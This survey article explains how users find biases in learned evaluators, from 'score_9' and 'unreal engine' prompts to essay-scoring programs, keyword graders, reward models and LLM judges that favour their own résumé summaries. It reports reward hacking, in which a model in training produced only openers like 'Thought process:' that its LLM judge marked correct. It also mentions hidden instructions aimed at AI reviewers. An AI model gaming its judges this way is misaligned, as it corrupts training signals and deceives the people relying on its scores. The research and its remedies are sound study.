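# How user communities discover the quirks and biases of learned evaluators

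## Learned evaluators and how a crowd searches them

Users of Pony Diffusion V6, a program that draws cartoon and animal characters from text descriptions, type the tag "score_9" at the start of a prompt to get better-looking pictures. The developer's page, *Pony Diffusion V6*, recommends six tags, starting with "score_9, score_8_up" and counting down to "score_4_up", followed by whatever the user wants to see. The tags don't describe anything in the picture. *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*, an article by the developer on the image-model sharing site Civitai, explains why they work. The developer rated about 20,000 images by hand on a scale from 1 to 5, trained a small model to imitate those ratings, ran it over every candidate picture for the training set, and wrote the resulting grades into the captions. The image generator learned to associate high grades with a certain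 look, so it produces that look when a user types a high grade in the prompt.

The small model in the middle of that process is a learned evaluator, a trained model whose score stands in for human judgement of an image, a text or an answer. Developers use learned evaluators when human judgement is too slow or expensive to collect every time. These models sort billions of web images, grade essays, compare chatbots and supply the signal from which chatbots learn. Users seldom know exactly what raises a score, so they try things and share what seems to help. A magic word is a word or phrase that users believe improves results or scores beyond what its plain meaning explains. Some magic words do nothing, and others work for reasons other than a fault in an evaluator. A few expose an evaluator bias, a consistent tendency to give higher scores for a feature that does not make the work better by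 the standard the evaluator's makers intended.

### The main types of evaluator

Much of the image side of this story depends on CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image and a text match. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet to predict which caption goes with which image. CLIP turns each image and each text into a list of numbers of the same length, called an embedding. The smaller the angle between two embeddings, the better the match. People write words like "masterpiece" and "hd" in captions, as the Pony developer points out, so CLIP can also measure how closely a picture resembles the ones described that way, even though it wasn't trained to measure quality. It did this badly for ponies and furry cartoon characters, so the developer rated images by hand.

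An aesthetic predictor is a small model that takes CLIP's embedding of an image and predicts how highly people would rate its looks. The most influential is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which Christoph Schuhmann, founder of the non-profit LAION, built on his own. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how he built it. He combined 255,530 images with ratings from an online photography contest, 146,372 AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, and 26,730 web images rated by 18 volunteers. He chose the design and the mix of data largely by looking at the results and deciding what he liked. Stability AI then trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures with high scores from the predictor. The predictor is a weak measure of what people in general like. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026)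 gives its rank correlation with human ratings on one benchmark as 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

A reward model is a learned evaluator, usually fitted to human preferences, whose scores are used to train another model. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a chatbot then learns to write answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Image generators have reward models too, including PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, which researchers built on human preferences (*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, 2026).

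Many reward models turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

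Each comparison in the fitting data records which answer won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if most of the winning answers in a dataset happen to be detailed or polite, the model may give more weight to detail and politeness on all questions, including those where neither matters. Many evaluator biases begin this way, even when the people comparing the answers make no errors.

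An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates reward models that output a single number from generative ones, which write a critique or express a verdict through the probabilities of the next word. An LLM judge used to train another model is a generative reward model, but LLM judges can also mark exams or rank contest entries.

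### Where the evaluator sits

What a magic word can reveal about an evaluator depends on how directly the user's words reach it. In 2021, hobbyists' favourite program, VQGAN-CLIP, used CLIP to steer generation directly. The program made a picture, CLIP scored how well it matched the prompt, and the program altered the picture to raise the score, then repeated the cycle. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2022) includes examples that took 175 rounds. The user's words went straight into CLIP and set the target, which is how people came to type "unreal engine", the name of a video-game graphics program, into requests that had nothing to do with games.

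In later image generators, users are further removed from the evaluator. Stable Diffusion also contains a part of CLIP, but uses it to interpret the prompt, not to score the picture. The relevant evaluator was used earlier, to label the training data. LAION's predictor served as a filter, with about 1.2 billion images reaching a score of 4.5 and only some 625,000 reaching 6.5. Because the filter only determined which pictures remained, it gave users no word to type. Pony Diffusion's captions did include quality tags that users can type, but doing so still probes the generator, which has quirks of its own. One is the six-part formula. The developer wanted users to be able to ask for anything above a given grade, and so gave the best images the whole series of tags. The generator learned the series as a unit, which the developer noticed only after training was more than half done. Users therefore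 need the long string because of how the images were captioned, not because of the evaluator's preferences. According to Hugging Face's *Pony V7*, a copy of the successor's description, the quality tags have a much weaker effect in the new model, and "score_9" does not reliably improve the picture.

Some evaluators grade submitted work, such as essays, job applications or contest entries, and may return a score. If the system allows a second attempt, a writer can change one sentence and see whether the result changes, which is about as close to an experiment as an ordinary user can get.

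Users are furthest from an evaluator when it is used to reward a model in training. They never send anything to the reward model and see only the habits of the chatbot it helped to shape. Trying to infer the reward from those habits can easily mislead them. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a leading reward model and added a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open trivia questions, a change that did not appear in runs without the penalty. A user of that model might notice the overconfidence but would be unlikely to guess that a length penalty had caused it.

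### Three things a magic word can do

Often a magic word changes what the user is requesting. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) found that "white background" was the most frequent phrase in the Midjourney prompts it collected in late 2023, and that phrase produces a white background. "Cinematic" and "8k" are less obvious cases, but they may also specify a recognisable kind of picture. If so, a user who adds them and likes the result has learned how to request that kind of picture.

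A magic word can also appeal to a taste that people share, as "score_9" mostly does. The developer says the ratings follow one person's preferences, which many users evidently share. Even so, the developer suggests that users who want a particular artist's style try leaving the tags out, because the tags carry some bias of their own.

Whether an evaluator's preference counts as a bias depends on what its scores are meant to measure. Taylor and colleagues ran LAION's predictor over a large collection of paintings and found that 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, scored 6.5 or more, compared with one of 762 Picassos. Those scores may be about right as a forecast of how contest photographers would vote, but they are absurd as a measure of artistic merit. The source of a preference is harder to establish than the preference itself. Taylor and colleagues suggest that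 the contest photographs, about 60% of the training images, may explain the high scores for realism. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* finds inflated scores for anime and casual snapshots, and points to the images from AI-art communities, about a third of the training images. Each explanation fits the finding it came with, but that is only weak evidence that it is right.

A magic word exposes an evaluator bias only when it raises the score without raising quality. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually clear case. The researchers were training a language model on reasoning problems, using an LLM judge that compared each answer with a reference solution and replied yes or no. Training collapsed, and the model produced only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. The researchers then gave such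 empty answers to a range of judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, "Thought process:" alone passed as a correct answer 67% of the time with the judge from the failed run, 29% with GPT-4o and 0.5% with Claude 4. Differences of taste can't explain these verdicts, because the answer contained no solution. After the researchers added 20,000 empty openers, labelled as wrong, to a judge's 160,000 training examples, its error rate on these tricks fell to nearly zero.

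Most cases are less clear, because a longer or more detailed answer often is better. To show a bias, a tester needs a counterfactual pair and a judgment of quality from a source other than the evaluator being tested. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) bases its measure on such pairs, counting a feature as a bias when the reward model favours it on average and a stronger LLM judge does not. More ordinary preference data would not settle the matter. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions can explain the same set of human choices, so a feature that only accompanies quality can be indistinguishable from one that contributes to it.

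### The crowd as a search process

Users almost never build counterfactual pairs, but there are many of them and they run many trials. In a two-week sample of Stable Diffusion prompts from 2022, McCormack and colleagues counted about 10,000 users, who entered a median of 54 prompts each. The most active user entered 5,630. Midjourney returned four pictures for every prompt. Many of these trials took place in public channels on Discord, a chat service, where anyone could read the prompt beside the result and borrow from it.

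Thousands of people experimenting separately become a collective search when they copy from one another. Someone varies a prompt, others notice a good picture, and they copy the wording and vary it again. But people also copy wording just because they come across it. *Prompting AI Art* (2023) lists "trending on artstation", a reference to a portfolio site for commercial artists, among the community's "quality boosters". Oppenlaender notes that the phrase was part of the default prompt in Disco Diffusion, a free image program, so newcomers could use it without choosing it. McCormack and colleagues think early Stable Diffusion guides explain much of the phrase's popularity. How often a phrase appears therefore depends partly on who wrote the default prompts and guides. Shared prompts are also an incomplete record, since some people who sold their images kept their prompts secret.

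Users' tests of phrases lack a control. A user who adds a phrase, gets four new pictures and picks the best has changed both the wording and the random starting point, then kept only the best result. Suppose a phrase does nothing, so that a picture made with it beats a picture made without it half the time. If 1,000 users each make five comparisons, about 31 of them will see the phrase win all five, and those 31 have more reason to post their results than the others do. VQGAN-CLIP made fairer tests possible, because the same settings always produced the same image. Oppenlaender shows a picture of a landing UFO changing as he adds one phrase at a time, but only for one subject and one starting point.

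A search of this kind is good at finding large effects that are visible in a single output and depend on words people would think of typing. It also covers far more subjects than a laboratory is likely to put in a test set. It is poor at finding small average effects and features that no sensible person would try. Wang and colleagues had a program propose and test features, and it found that a leading reward model gave higher scores to answers about politics when there were three spaces between words. The average gain in one batch was 0.41, which under the Bradley-Terry formula raises an even chance of winning to 60%. The program reached extra spaces only after trying spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, and then doubled words, which lowered it further, and a person would probably have given up by then.

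Preferences that appear only on certain topics are easy to miss too. The same reward model favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mixture of prompts, so two users could report opposite experiences and both be right. A crowd also has trouble noticing any bias that its own members share. When Wang and colleagues asked about events that had never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with invented details. Such an answer looks well informed to a reader who does not know that the event is fictional.

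## Students and job applicants facing scoring software (from 2001)

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admission test for American graduate schools, has scored essays by computer since 1999 (Attali and Burstein, 2006, *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*). Its program, e-rater, measures features such as grammatical errors, organisation and the rarity of the words, and combines them using weights fitted to human readers' scores. That makes it a learned evaluator, though a far simpler one than a reward model. Good essays usually have the features it rewards, but a bad essay can have them too.

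### Essays written to mislead e-rater

To find out how easily e-rater could be fooled, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited people to trick it. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. For each of two GRE topics, the researchers asked them to write one essay that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, marked the essays on the program's six-point scale.

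The writers were much better at raising scores than at lowering them. Powers and colleagues report that 26 of the 30 essays meant to score too high did, compared with 10 of the 24 meant to score too low. Of the 26, three beat the readers' average by three points or more, five by two to three points, twelve by one or one and a half, and six by half a point. The largest gaps came from writing some paragraphs and then repeating them, word for word or with a few key words swapped and the sentences reordered. Rambling and faulty logic also worked, as long as the writer used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

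The tricks may not have caused some of the smaller gaps. An earlier ETS study, *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (2000), noted that e-rater's scores tended to cluster in the middle of the scale, and a program that does this will overrate any bad essay. Clustering is a weaker explanation for the eight essays with gaps of two points or more. E-rater's scores for the whole set had a correlation of only about 0.4 with each reader's, while the two readers' scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. The program looks much better on ordinary GRE essays. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) found that, on one of the two essay types, a later version agreed with a human reader slightly more closely than a second human did, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.74. But this agreement is poor evidence of how well the program scores essays written to fool it, since the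 writers of ordinary essays aren't trying to do that.

ETS responded by adding flags that send repetitive essays straight to human raters. It also limited e-rater's role when it adopted the program for the GRE in 2008, but for a different reason. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) compared e-rater with human readers on more than 750,000 essays and found that it scored test takers in China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than the readers did. ETS therefore kept the human score as the result and used e-rater only to check it. If the two differ by more than half a point, a second person reads the essay and the candidate gets the average of the human scores, so fooling e-rater mostly just leads to another human reading.

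Les Perelman of MIT, a critic of automated scoring, takes the Chinese scores as a sign that coaching works. The test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, in *a few more e rater notes*, quotes him and describes one method, in which the tutor assumes that an argument about health can support almost any position and teaches a ready-made opening sentence with a blank for the topic. A blog is weak evidence of how common the method is, and the score gap could have other causes. But the method makes sense against a program that counts features, because a memorised sentence supplies correct grammar and a transition phrase whatever the question.

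### BABEL and the ETS detector

Perelman's own demonstration was the BABEL generator, which turns a few keywords into pages of grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. One essay on snow and holidays includes the sentence "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* explains that Perelman wanted to show that scoring programs rely on numerical proxies for good writing, which students could insert into any paper, however incoherent. His web page *BABEL Generator* presents e-rater's scores for 38 such essays. Another essay got a zero, with a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

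ETS then tested BABEL on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 essays on 100 test topics and ran them through e-rater. The 2014 version gave most of the essays a 4 or a 5 and flagged none of them. A 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores, but they were still much higher than the essays deserved.

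The researchers also compared the BABEL essays with real ones that had received similar scores from e-rater. The two groups' vocabulary measurements did not overlap at all, so the program's own data were enough to show that something was wrong. But e-rater only added its measurements up. It did not check whether any real essay had ever combined such values, so it counted an absurd quantity of rare words as a strength.

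Cahill and colleagues used the same measurements to train a detector, which separated 21,851 BABEL essays from 19,409 real ones without error. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from actual tests. It flagged 90, and human readers had already given 89 of those the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", since BABEL was a research tool that no student could use in an examination. According to a commentary carried by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, ETS had set out to catch its critics, not to improve the scoring. Cahill and colleagues also thought it unlikely that a student would produce such text in a test, and warned that essays with only some nonsense would be harder to catch. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between an essay's words.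 It separated BABEL essays from real ones well on four of the five writing tasks, but the two groups overlapped considerably on the fifth, a summary of two sources.

Cahill and colleagues summarise a 2014 study in which Bejar and colleagues tested whether using a few fancier words would raise a student's score. Bejar's team replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, which came close to making counterfactual pairs. Between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. BABEL exposed a real fault in e-rater, but a student who swapped in a few long words would usually have gained nothing.

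### Keywords at Edgenuity

Some pupils worked out a scoring rule that nobody had described to them. In 2020, during the pandemic, more than 20,000 American schools were using the online course platform Edgenuity, according to *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, Privacy International's summary of a report by the technology site The Verge. Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, received 50 out of 100 on a history assignment less than a second after he submitted it. His mother Dana, a history professor, realised that no teacher could have read it. According to The Verge's account, which Slashdot quotes at length, she watched him complete more assignments, looked at the correct answers that Edgenuity revealed at the end, and guessed that the program was checking for keywords. Lazare began adding lists of likely keywords to his answers and got full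 marks. Fox Business retold the story in *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*.

Other pupils simply pasted the question into the answer box, reasoning that it probably contained the right words. One of them told The Verge that this earned full credit "pretty much every time", in a passage that Techdirt quotes in *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*. Higgins and Heilman (2014), whose work Cahill and colleagues also describe, had already tested something similar on three open-source scorers. They altered short answers in several ways, including by reusing words from the question. Some simple tricks had large effects, but how large depended heavily on the program.

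The Independent found Edgenuity's scoring rule on the company's website. Where an activity used keywords for scoring, an answer with none of them earned 0% and an answer with at least one earned 100%. By that description, the grader simply matched words and was not a learned evaluator. The rule would also explain Lazare's 50, if half his answers contained a keyword. One keyword was enough, but long lists made sense for someone who didn't know which word counted. The pupils could work this out quickly because they had an instant score, a model answer to compare with their own, and another assignment on which to test their guess. Short answers were only a small part of their work, and teachers could review the grades, though pupils said they saw little sign of teachers doing so.

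### What the theory of strategic classification adds

Whether anyone uses a trick depends partly on what it costs. Pasting a question into a box costs nothing, whereas memorising pages of BABEL prose would be harder than learning to write an essay. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, made this trade-off the centre of a mathematical model. An institution publishes a rule $f$ that accepts an applicant ($+1$) or rejects them ($-1$). An applicant with features $x$ can change them to $x'$ at a cost $c(x, x')$, and chooses the $x'$ that maximises

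$$f(x') - c(x, x')$$

Turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2 to applicants, so they change their features only if they can get in for less than 2. The institution wants to judge applicants by their original features, but has to choose its rule knowing that applicants will respond to it.

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that favours children from homes with many books, because the number of books predicts success. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books, and on the model's scale admission is worth 2 to a family and each extra book costs 0.05. A family will then buy at most 39 books, because 40 would cost as much as admission is worth. If the school announces a threshold of 100, every family with 61 or more gets in. If it announces 139, a family with 100 books buys 39 and gets in, while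 a family with 99 would need 40 and doesn't bother. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted, but those with 100 to 138 books have to buy some they will never read.

Another option is to keep the rule secret, but people then try to learn it from one another, as users of image generators do. In Germany, a campaign called OpenSCHUFA collected data from volunteers to reconstruct a secret credit score. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and models applicants who see the features and results of others, such as friends, and respond to their best guess at the rule.

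Suppose the school keeps its threshold of 139 secret and friends' results lead families to believe it is 130. That guess is wrong only for homes with 130 to 138 books. But every family with 91 to 129 books now buys just enough to reach 130, and the school rejects them all, along with the families who already had 130 to 138 and thought they were safe. Everyone who started with 100 to 138 books would have got in under the published rule, so a mistake about nine possible book counts has changed the result for 39.

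Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as an institution's error rate when people respond to a guess at its rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule. In the example, the second rate is zero, so the price of opacity is the share of families with 100 to 138 books. It can be negative, because wrong guesses sometimes cancel the institution's mistakes. But in experiments with data on loan requests, it could be large, and secrecy could disproportionately harm people with few social connections. An institution could instead reveal part of its rule, but *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that finding the best part to reveal is computationally intractable in general.

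Every change described so far has been gaming, since unread books do nothing for the child. Some responses to a rule are real improvements, as when a borrower starts paying bills on time. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) examines who improves when groups learn a hidden rule from their own members. In its model, the score is a weighted sum of features, the effort a change requires grows with the square of its size, and each group can learn only the weights of features that vary among its members.

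Suppose an essay scorer gives 0.8 points for each unit of practice and 0.6 for each unit of stock phrases, but only practice improves a student's writing. Adding $d$ units takes $d^2$ of effort for practice and $\tfrac{1}{2}d^2$ for phrases, measured in points. Students who know both weights maximize their score minus effort by adding 0.4 units of practice and 0.6 of phrases, which raises their score by 0.68 and makes them better writers. In a group where nobody has practised and people differ only in their use of phrases, students can discover only the weight on phrases. They add 0.6 units of phrases and gain 0.36 points, but their writing doesn't improve. They are as rational as the first group, but they have learned only the part of the scoring rule that rewards gaming.

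Bechavod and colleagues prove the stronger result that some groups can end up with lower true quality than they started with, even if the institution chooses its rule to maximise total improvement. This doesn't happen under certain conditions, such as when the groups face similar costs. In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) model applicants who receive a noisy signal of the rule. If applicants take the signal at face value, the gap in outcomes between groups with different costs can grow without limit as the noise increases, but the gap stays bounded if they weigh the signal against what they already believed. A user who copies a magic word from a forum without testing it is closer to the applicants who take the signal at face value.

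### Language models that screen applicants

Job applicants usually have less to learn from than Edgenuity's pupils, because a rejection comes without a score or a model answer. Many now write their résumés with a language model, and many employers use one to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether an LLM judge favours its own prose. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common, and had several models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the résumé. The judge was given the human summary and its own in random order and chose the stronger one. Both summaries described the same candidate, and the researchers set limits on length because LLM judges can favour longer text.

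The larger models overwhelmingly chose their own summaries over human ones. After controls for features such as tone, sentence structure and word count, the preference ranged from 67% to 82%, with GPT-4o the highest. Each figure is the gap between two selection rates, so 82% means GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. The smallest model tested, with a billion parameters, showed no such preference. Because writing features are an imperfect measure of quality, the researchers also asked 18 people to compare summaries. The three models in that test tended to choose their own version even where people had judged the human one better. The preference was generally weaker, but still present, when the models only polished the applicant's text.

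It is less clear whether models prefer their own writing or the writing of language models in general. When GPT-4o compared its summaries with those of DeepSeek-V3, it more often chose DeepSeek's. DeepSeek favoured its own summaries over those of two rivals, but by only 12 and 15.5 percentage points after the controls, and the advantage was not statistically significant when the researchers used human judgments as the standard. The advice to use the employer's model may therefore be only partly right. The study gives applicants good reason to think that a summary by that model will beat a human one, but much weaker reason to think that it will beat another model's.

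Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. The judge chose four finalists from ten résumés, a human-written and a machine-written version for each of five candidates. Xu and colleagues estimated the advantage of the machine-written versions at 23% to 60%, with the largest effects in fields such as sales and accounting. The effect on actual hiring could be considerably smaller, because real applicants differ in their qualifications and real screening is usually for a particular job.

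Two remedies reduced the preference. Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut the figure from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Meta's LLaMA 3.3. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut GPT-4o's figure to 30%. That drop doesn't necessarily mean the judging improved. The small models had little or no preference for their own writing, but they may also be poor judges, and two voters choosing almost at random would weaken any preference, including a justified one.

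The models in the résumé study date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures may not hold for current ones. Xu and colleagues still expect it to remain common for language models to both write and judge the same material. Academic publishing could face the same problem, since researchers polish manuscripts with language models while conferences and journals experiment with using them in peer review. But a preference measured on short career summaries may not carry over to scientific papers, where a reviewer also has to assess methods and results. Some people also hide instructions to AI readers in the documents they submit, but that is an attempt to command the evaluator and reveals little about what it rewards.

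## Images steered by CLIP and the phrase "unreal engine" (2021)

Students and job applicants who faced scoring software had to change their own work to raise a score. VQGAN+CLIP, hobbyists' favourite image program in 2021, automatically changed the image to raise its CLIP score. Users soon found that adding "unreal engine" to a prompt made the pictures look much better. Because the prompt went directly into CLIP, the episode is a good test of whether such a phrase exploits a flaw in the evaluator or just specifies what it should measure.

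### How VQGAN+CLIP made a picture

The program combined two existing models without training either further. VQGAN generates a picture from a grid of numbers called a latent code. It takes no text, so CLIP has to connect the picture to the prompt. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works.

The program starts from random noise. VQGAN matches each part of the code to the nearest entry in a fixed list it learned in training, and converts the result into an image. CLIP turns the image and the prompt into embeddings, and the program measures the angle between them. It then uses gradient descent, calculating how a small change to each number in the code would affect that angle and moving all the numbers slightly in the directions that reduce it. Crowson and colleagues repeated this cycle 400 times for each picture in their experiments.

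A single picture gives the program noisy guidance, so it makes many altered copies, by cropping, flipping, recolouring and adding noise, and averages over them. It also penalises large values in the code, because without a penalty the picture often contains patches of unwanted texture. Altogether, it tries to minimise

$$L(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k(z)^2 + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^2$$

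Here $z$ is the latent code, made up of $N$ numbers, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between CLIP's embedding of the prompt and its embedding of the $k$-th altered copy. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and shrinks during the run. The prompt affects only the angles, so adding "unreal engine" changes the picture by moving the prompt's embedding, not by acting on the generator directly.

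Users could also enter several prompts, separated by a vertical bar. The program calculated a loss for each and added them up, so "a stone temple | unreal engine" pulled the picture towards both prompts. Users could give each prompt its own weight, including a negative one. Oppenlaender gives the example of "heart:-1", which keeps heart shapes out of pictures about love.

### How the phrase spread

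OpenAI released CLIP on 5 January 2021, and hobbyists were using it to steer image generators within a day. Charlie Snell tells the story in ML@Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*. An early program called The Big Sleep made strange, dreamlike pictures, and around April hobbyists switched to a different generator, VQGAN. Snell credits jbustter, a user on the Discord server of the open research group EleutherAI, with noticing that the phrase "rendered in unreal engine" made pictures look much more realistic.

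Aran Komatsuzaki, an AI researcher, brought the phrase to a wider audience on Twitter on 31 May. Komatsuzaki (2021) wrote that image quality "dramatically improves" with the phrase and that people were calling it the "unreal engine trick". His example, an angel of air, was someone else's picture from the EleutherAI server, and he didn't have the settings when a reader who had got a different result asked for them.

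Crowson shared a notebook, a web page of ready-to-run code, that let anyone try the phrase for free on Google's computers. A run took nearly 16 minutes on a graphics card available to free accounts. A user called BoneAmputee built a bot that made pictures on request in EleutherAI's Discord server. One of its users collected effective words and turned them into *Tagnet*, a tool for exploring which words people used together. Commercial websites followed, and Crowson and colleagues put total use on a group of these sites at more than 10 million. They also noticed that users strongly preferred rewriting their prompts to the usual machine learning approach of improving the program.

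According to Snell, people were combining phrases within a couple of weeks, as in "trending on artstation | unreal engine". The combinations produced impressive pictures but made it hard to tell which phrase had helped.

### Side-by-side tests

Some users compared prompts more carefully. In July Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, described her comparisons in *The art of asking nicely*. She asked for "a herd of sheep grazing on a lush green hillside" and got a flat landscape with objects that could have been sheep or cauliflowers. Adding "Amazing awesome and epic" noticeably improved the image. A longer addition that combined Disney, Artstation and Unreal Engine produced richer colours and more dramatic light, but the sheep now looked like bundles of cloth. The most effective phrase she found was "dramatic atmospheric ultra high definition free desktop wallpaper", which she said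 she hated.

Sotala (2021), in *Experimentation with AI-generated images (VQGAN+CLIP)*, posted the results of 30 related prompts, most of them about "solarpunk airships fleeing a dragon". He wanted only the words to change, so he kept the same seed, the number that determines the random starting point. A friend who contributed some of the pictures later said he had forgotten to fix the seed, which Sotala had never suspected. So strong style names such as Salvador Dalí may affect the general look more than the starting point does. The program was worse at depicting the sentence as a whole, and Sotala wasn't sure that any of the pictures showed anything fleeing.

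The largest of the users' own tests came from NightCafe, a website that sold access to the program. For *VQGAN+CLIP Keyword Modifier Comparison*, it took one picture of a "scary skeleton astronaut in space" and developed it further with each of 126 added words or phrases. The names of 3D graphics programs, including Unreal Engine, stood out, while "futuristic", "mystical" and "dream" changed little. NightCafe wondered whether CLIP associated those words only weakly with a particular look, or whether the words were too broad to imply one. "Futuristic" may also have added little because the picture already showed an astronaut in space. Every modified picture also went through 400 more rounds of adjustment than the original, which could explain some of the apparent improvement.

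In Roboflow's *Experimenting with CLIP and VQGAN to Create AI Generated Art* (2021), Brad Dwyer reported that the trick "didn't actually help that much" with a raccoon driving a tractor. The picture was more vibrant, but it matched the request less well and contained odd walls and bits of text. The way he entered the prompt probably explains part of this. "Raccoon driving a tractor | trending on artstation | unreal engine" has three targets, and with equal weights only a third of the objective concerns the requested scene. Dwyer had better results with "raccoon | driving | tractor | raccoon driving a tractor | unreal engine", where four of the five targets describe the scene.

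Liu and Chilton (2021) also tested the program in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, evaluating 5,493 pictures in five experiments. In one experiment, they phrased each combination of subject and style in nine ways, such as "love in the style of abstract art" and "an abstract painting of love". Two people with art backgrounds picked out any pictures that were clearly better or worse than the rest, and no significant pattern emerged. Liu and Chilton advise users to concentrate on keywords rather than phrasing. The advice is reasonable, but the evidence is thin because the two judges agreed hardly more often than chance.

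Liu and Chilton found that changing the seed made a significant difference when the prompt stayed the same. This is a problem for most of the users' comparisons, including the careful ones, because a phrase that helps with one seed may not help with another. Larger controlled tests of image keywords came later and mostly used other generators.

### Did the phrase fool CLIP or instruct it?

The usual explanation for the trick, which Snell suggests, is that CLIP was trained on many video-game images with "rendered in Unreal Engine" in their captions, so the phrase moves the target towards the look of those images. Without it, "a herd of sheep" fits a dull snapshot of sheep as well as a beautiful one. CLIP's training data is not public, as the community database *Image Synthesis Style Studies* notes, so outsiders can't check the captions, though they can test whether the phrase behaves as the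 explanation predicts.

One prediction is that a phrase should also add whatever else tends to appear in images with that caption, and it often did. Liu and Chilton found that "unreal engine" put textured rocks and grass into most scenes, like those in a game. NightCafe's astronaut image gained a spaceship interior with both Unreal Engine and CryEngine, another program for making games. Unlimited Dream Co.'s *Writing good VQGAN+CLIP prompts part one* compares versions of a stone temple made with the same seed. "Trending on Artstation" added a painterly look, a lot of cyan, red and purple, and some monks that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

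Shane's sheep came out worse than the temple. Adding the name of the television painter Bob Ross to the prompt improved the composition but gave the sheep his hair. Adding "Award winning National Geographic Photography" produced good cliffs and trees, but the sheep looked like people crawling under green blankets. The phrases therefore did more than raise the quality of the images.

Similar evidence comes from words with two meanings, such as "mola," which is both a Latin American folk art and a kind of fish. When Liu and Chilton asked for pictures in the mola style, everything came out blue and many of the subjects looked like fish. This would be expected if the program followed the word's associations without distinguishing between its meanings.

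CLIP may also favour polished pictures in general, with the phrase triggering this preference. If so, it should be hard to get a crude picture by asking for one, but Crowson and colleagues asked for "a child's drawing of a baseball game" and got something suitably rough. They also requested pictures in the style of six artists and ran the results through Google's reverse image search. Each time, the closest match was a real painting by the named artist. The search results matter because CLIP's own score could not show whether the program had fooled CLIP.

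There are clear cases of people and programs fooling CLIP, and they look quite different. Before Dwyer tried VQGAN+CLIP, he had helped to build paint.wtf, an online game in which people draw a given phrase and CLIP ranks the drawings. As Roboflow's *Zero-Shot Content Moderation with OpenAI's New CLIP Model* (2021) explains, some players just wrote the phrase on the canvas. CLIP gives high scores to pictures that contain the right words, since it learned from images in which text was often visible. The developers responded by changing the score to

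$$\text{score} = \text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{prompt}) - \text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{"written letters"})$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so that a higher number means a closer match.

VQGAN+CLIP sometimes used the same trick without any user's help. When Liu and Chilton asked for happiness in the style of Dadaism, it produced a picture with "DADA" written across it. Sotala's friend added "text:-1", an instruction to avoid text, to one of his prompts.

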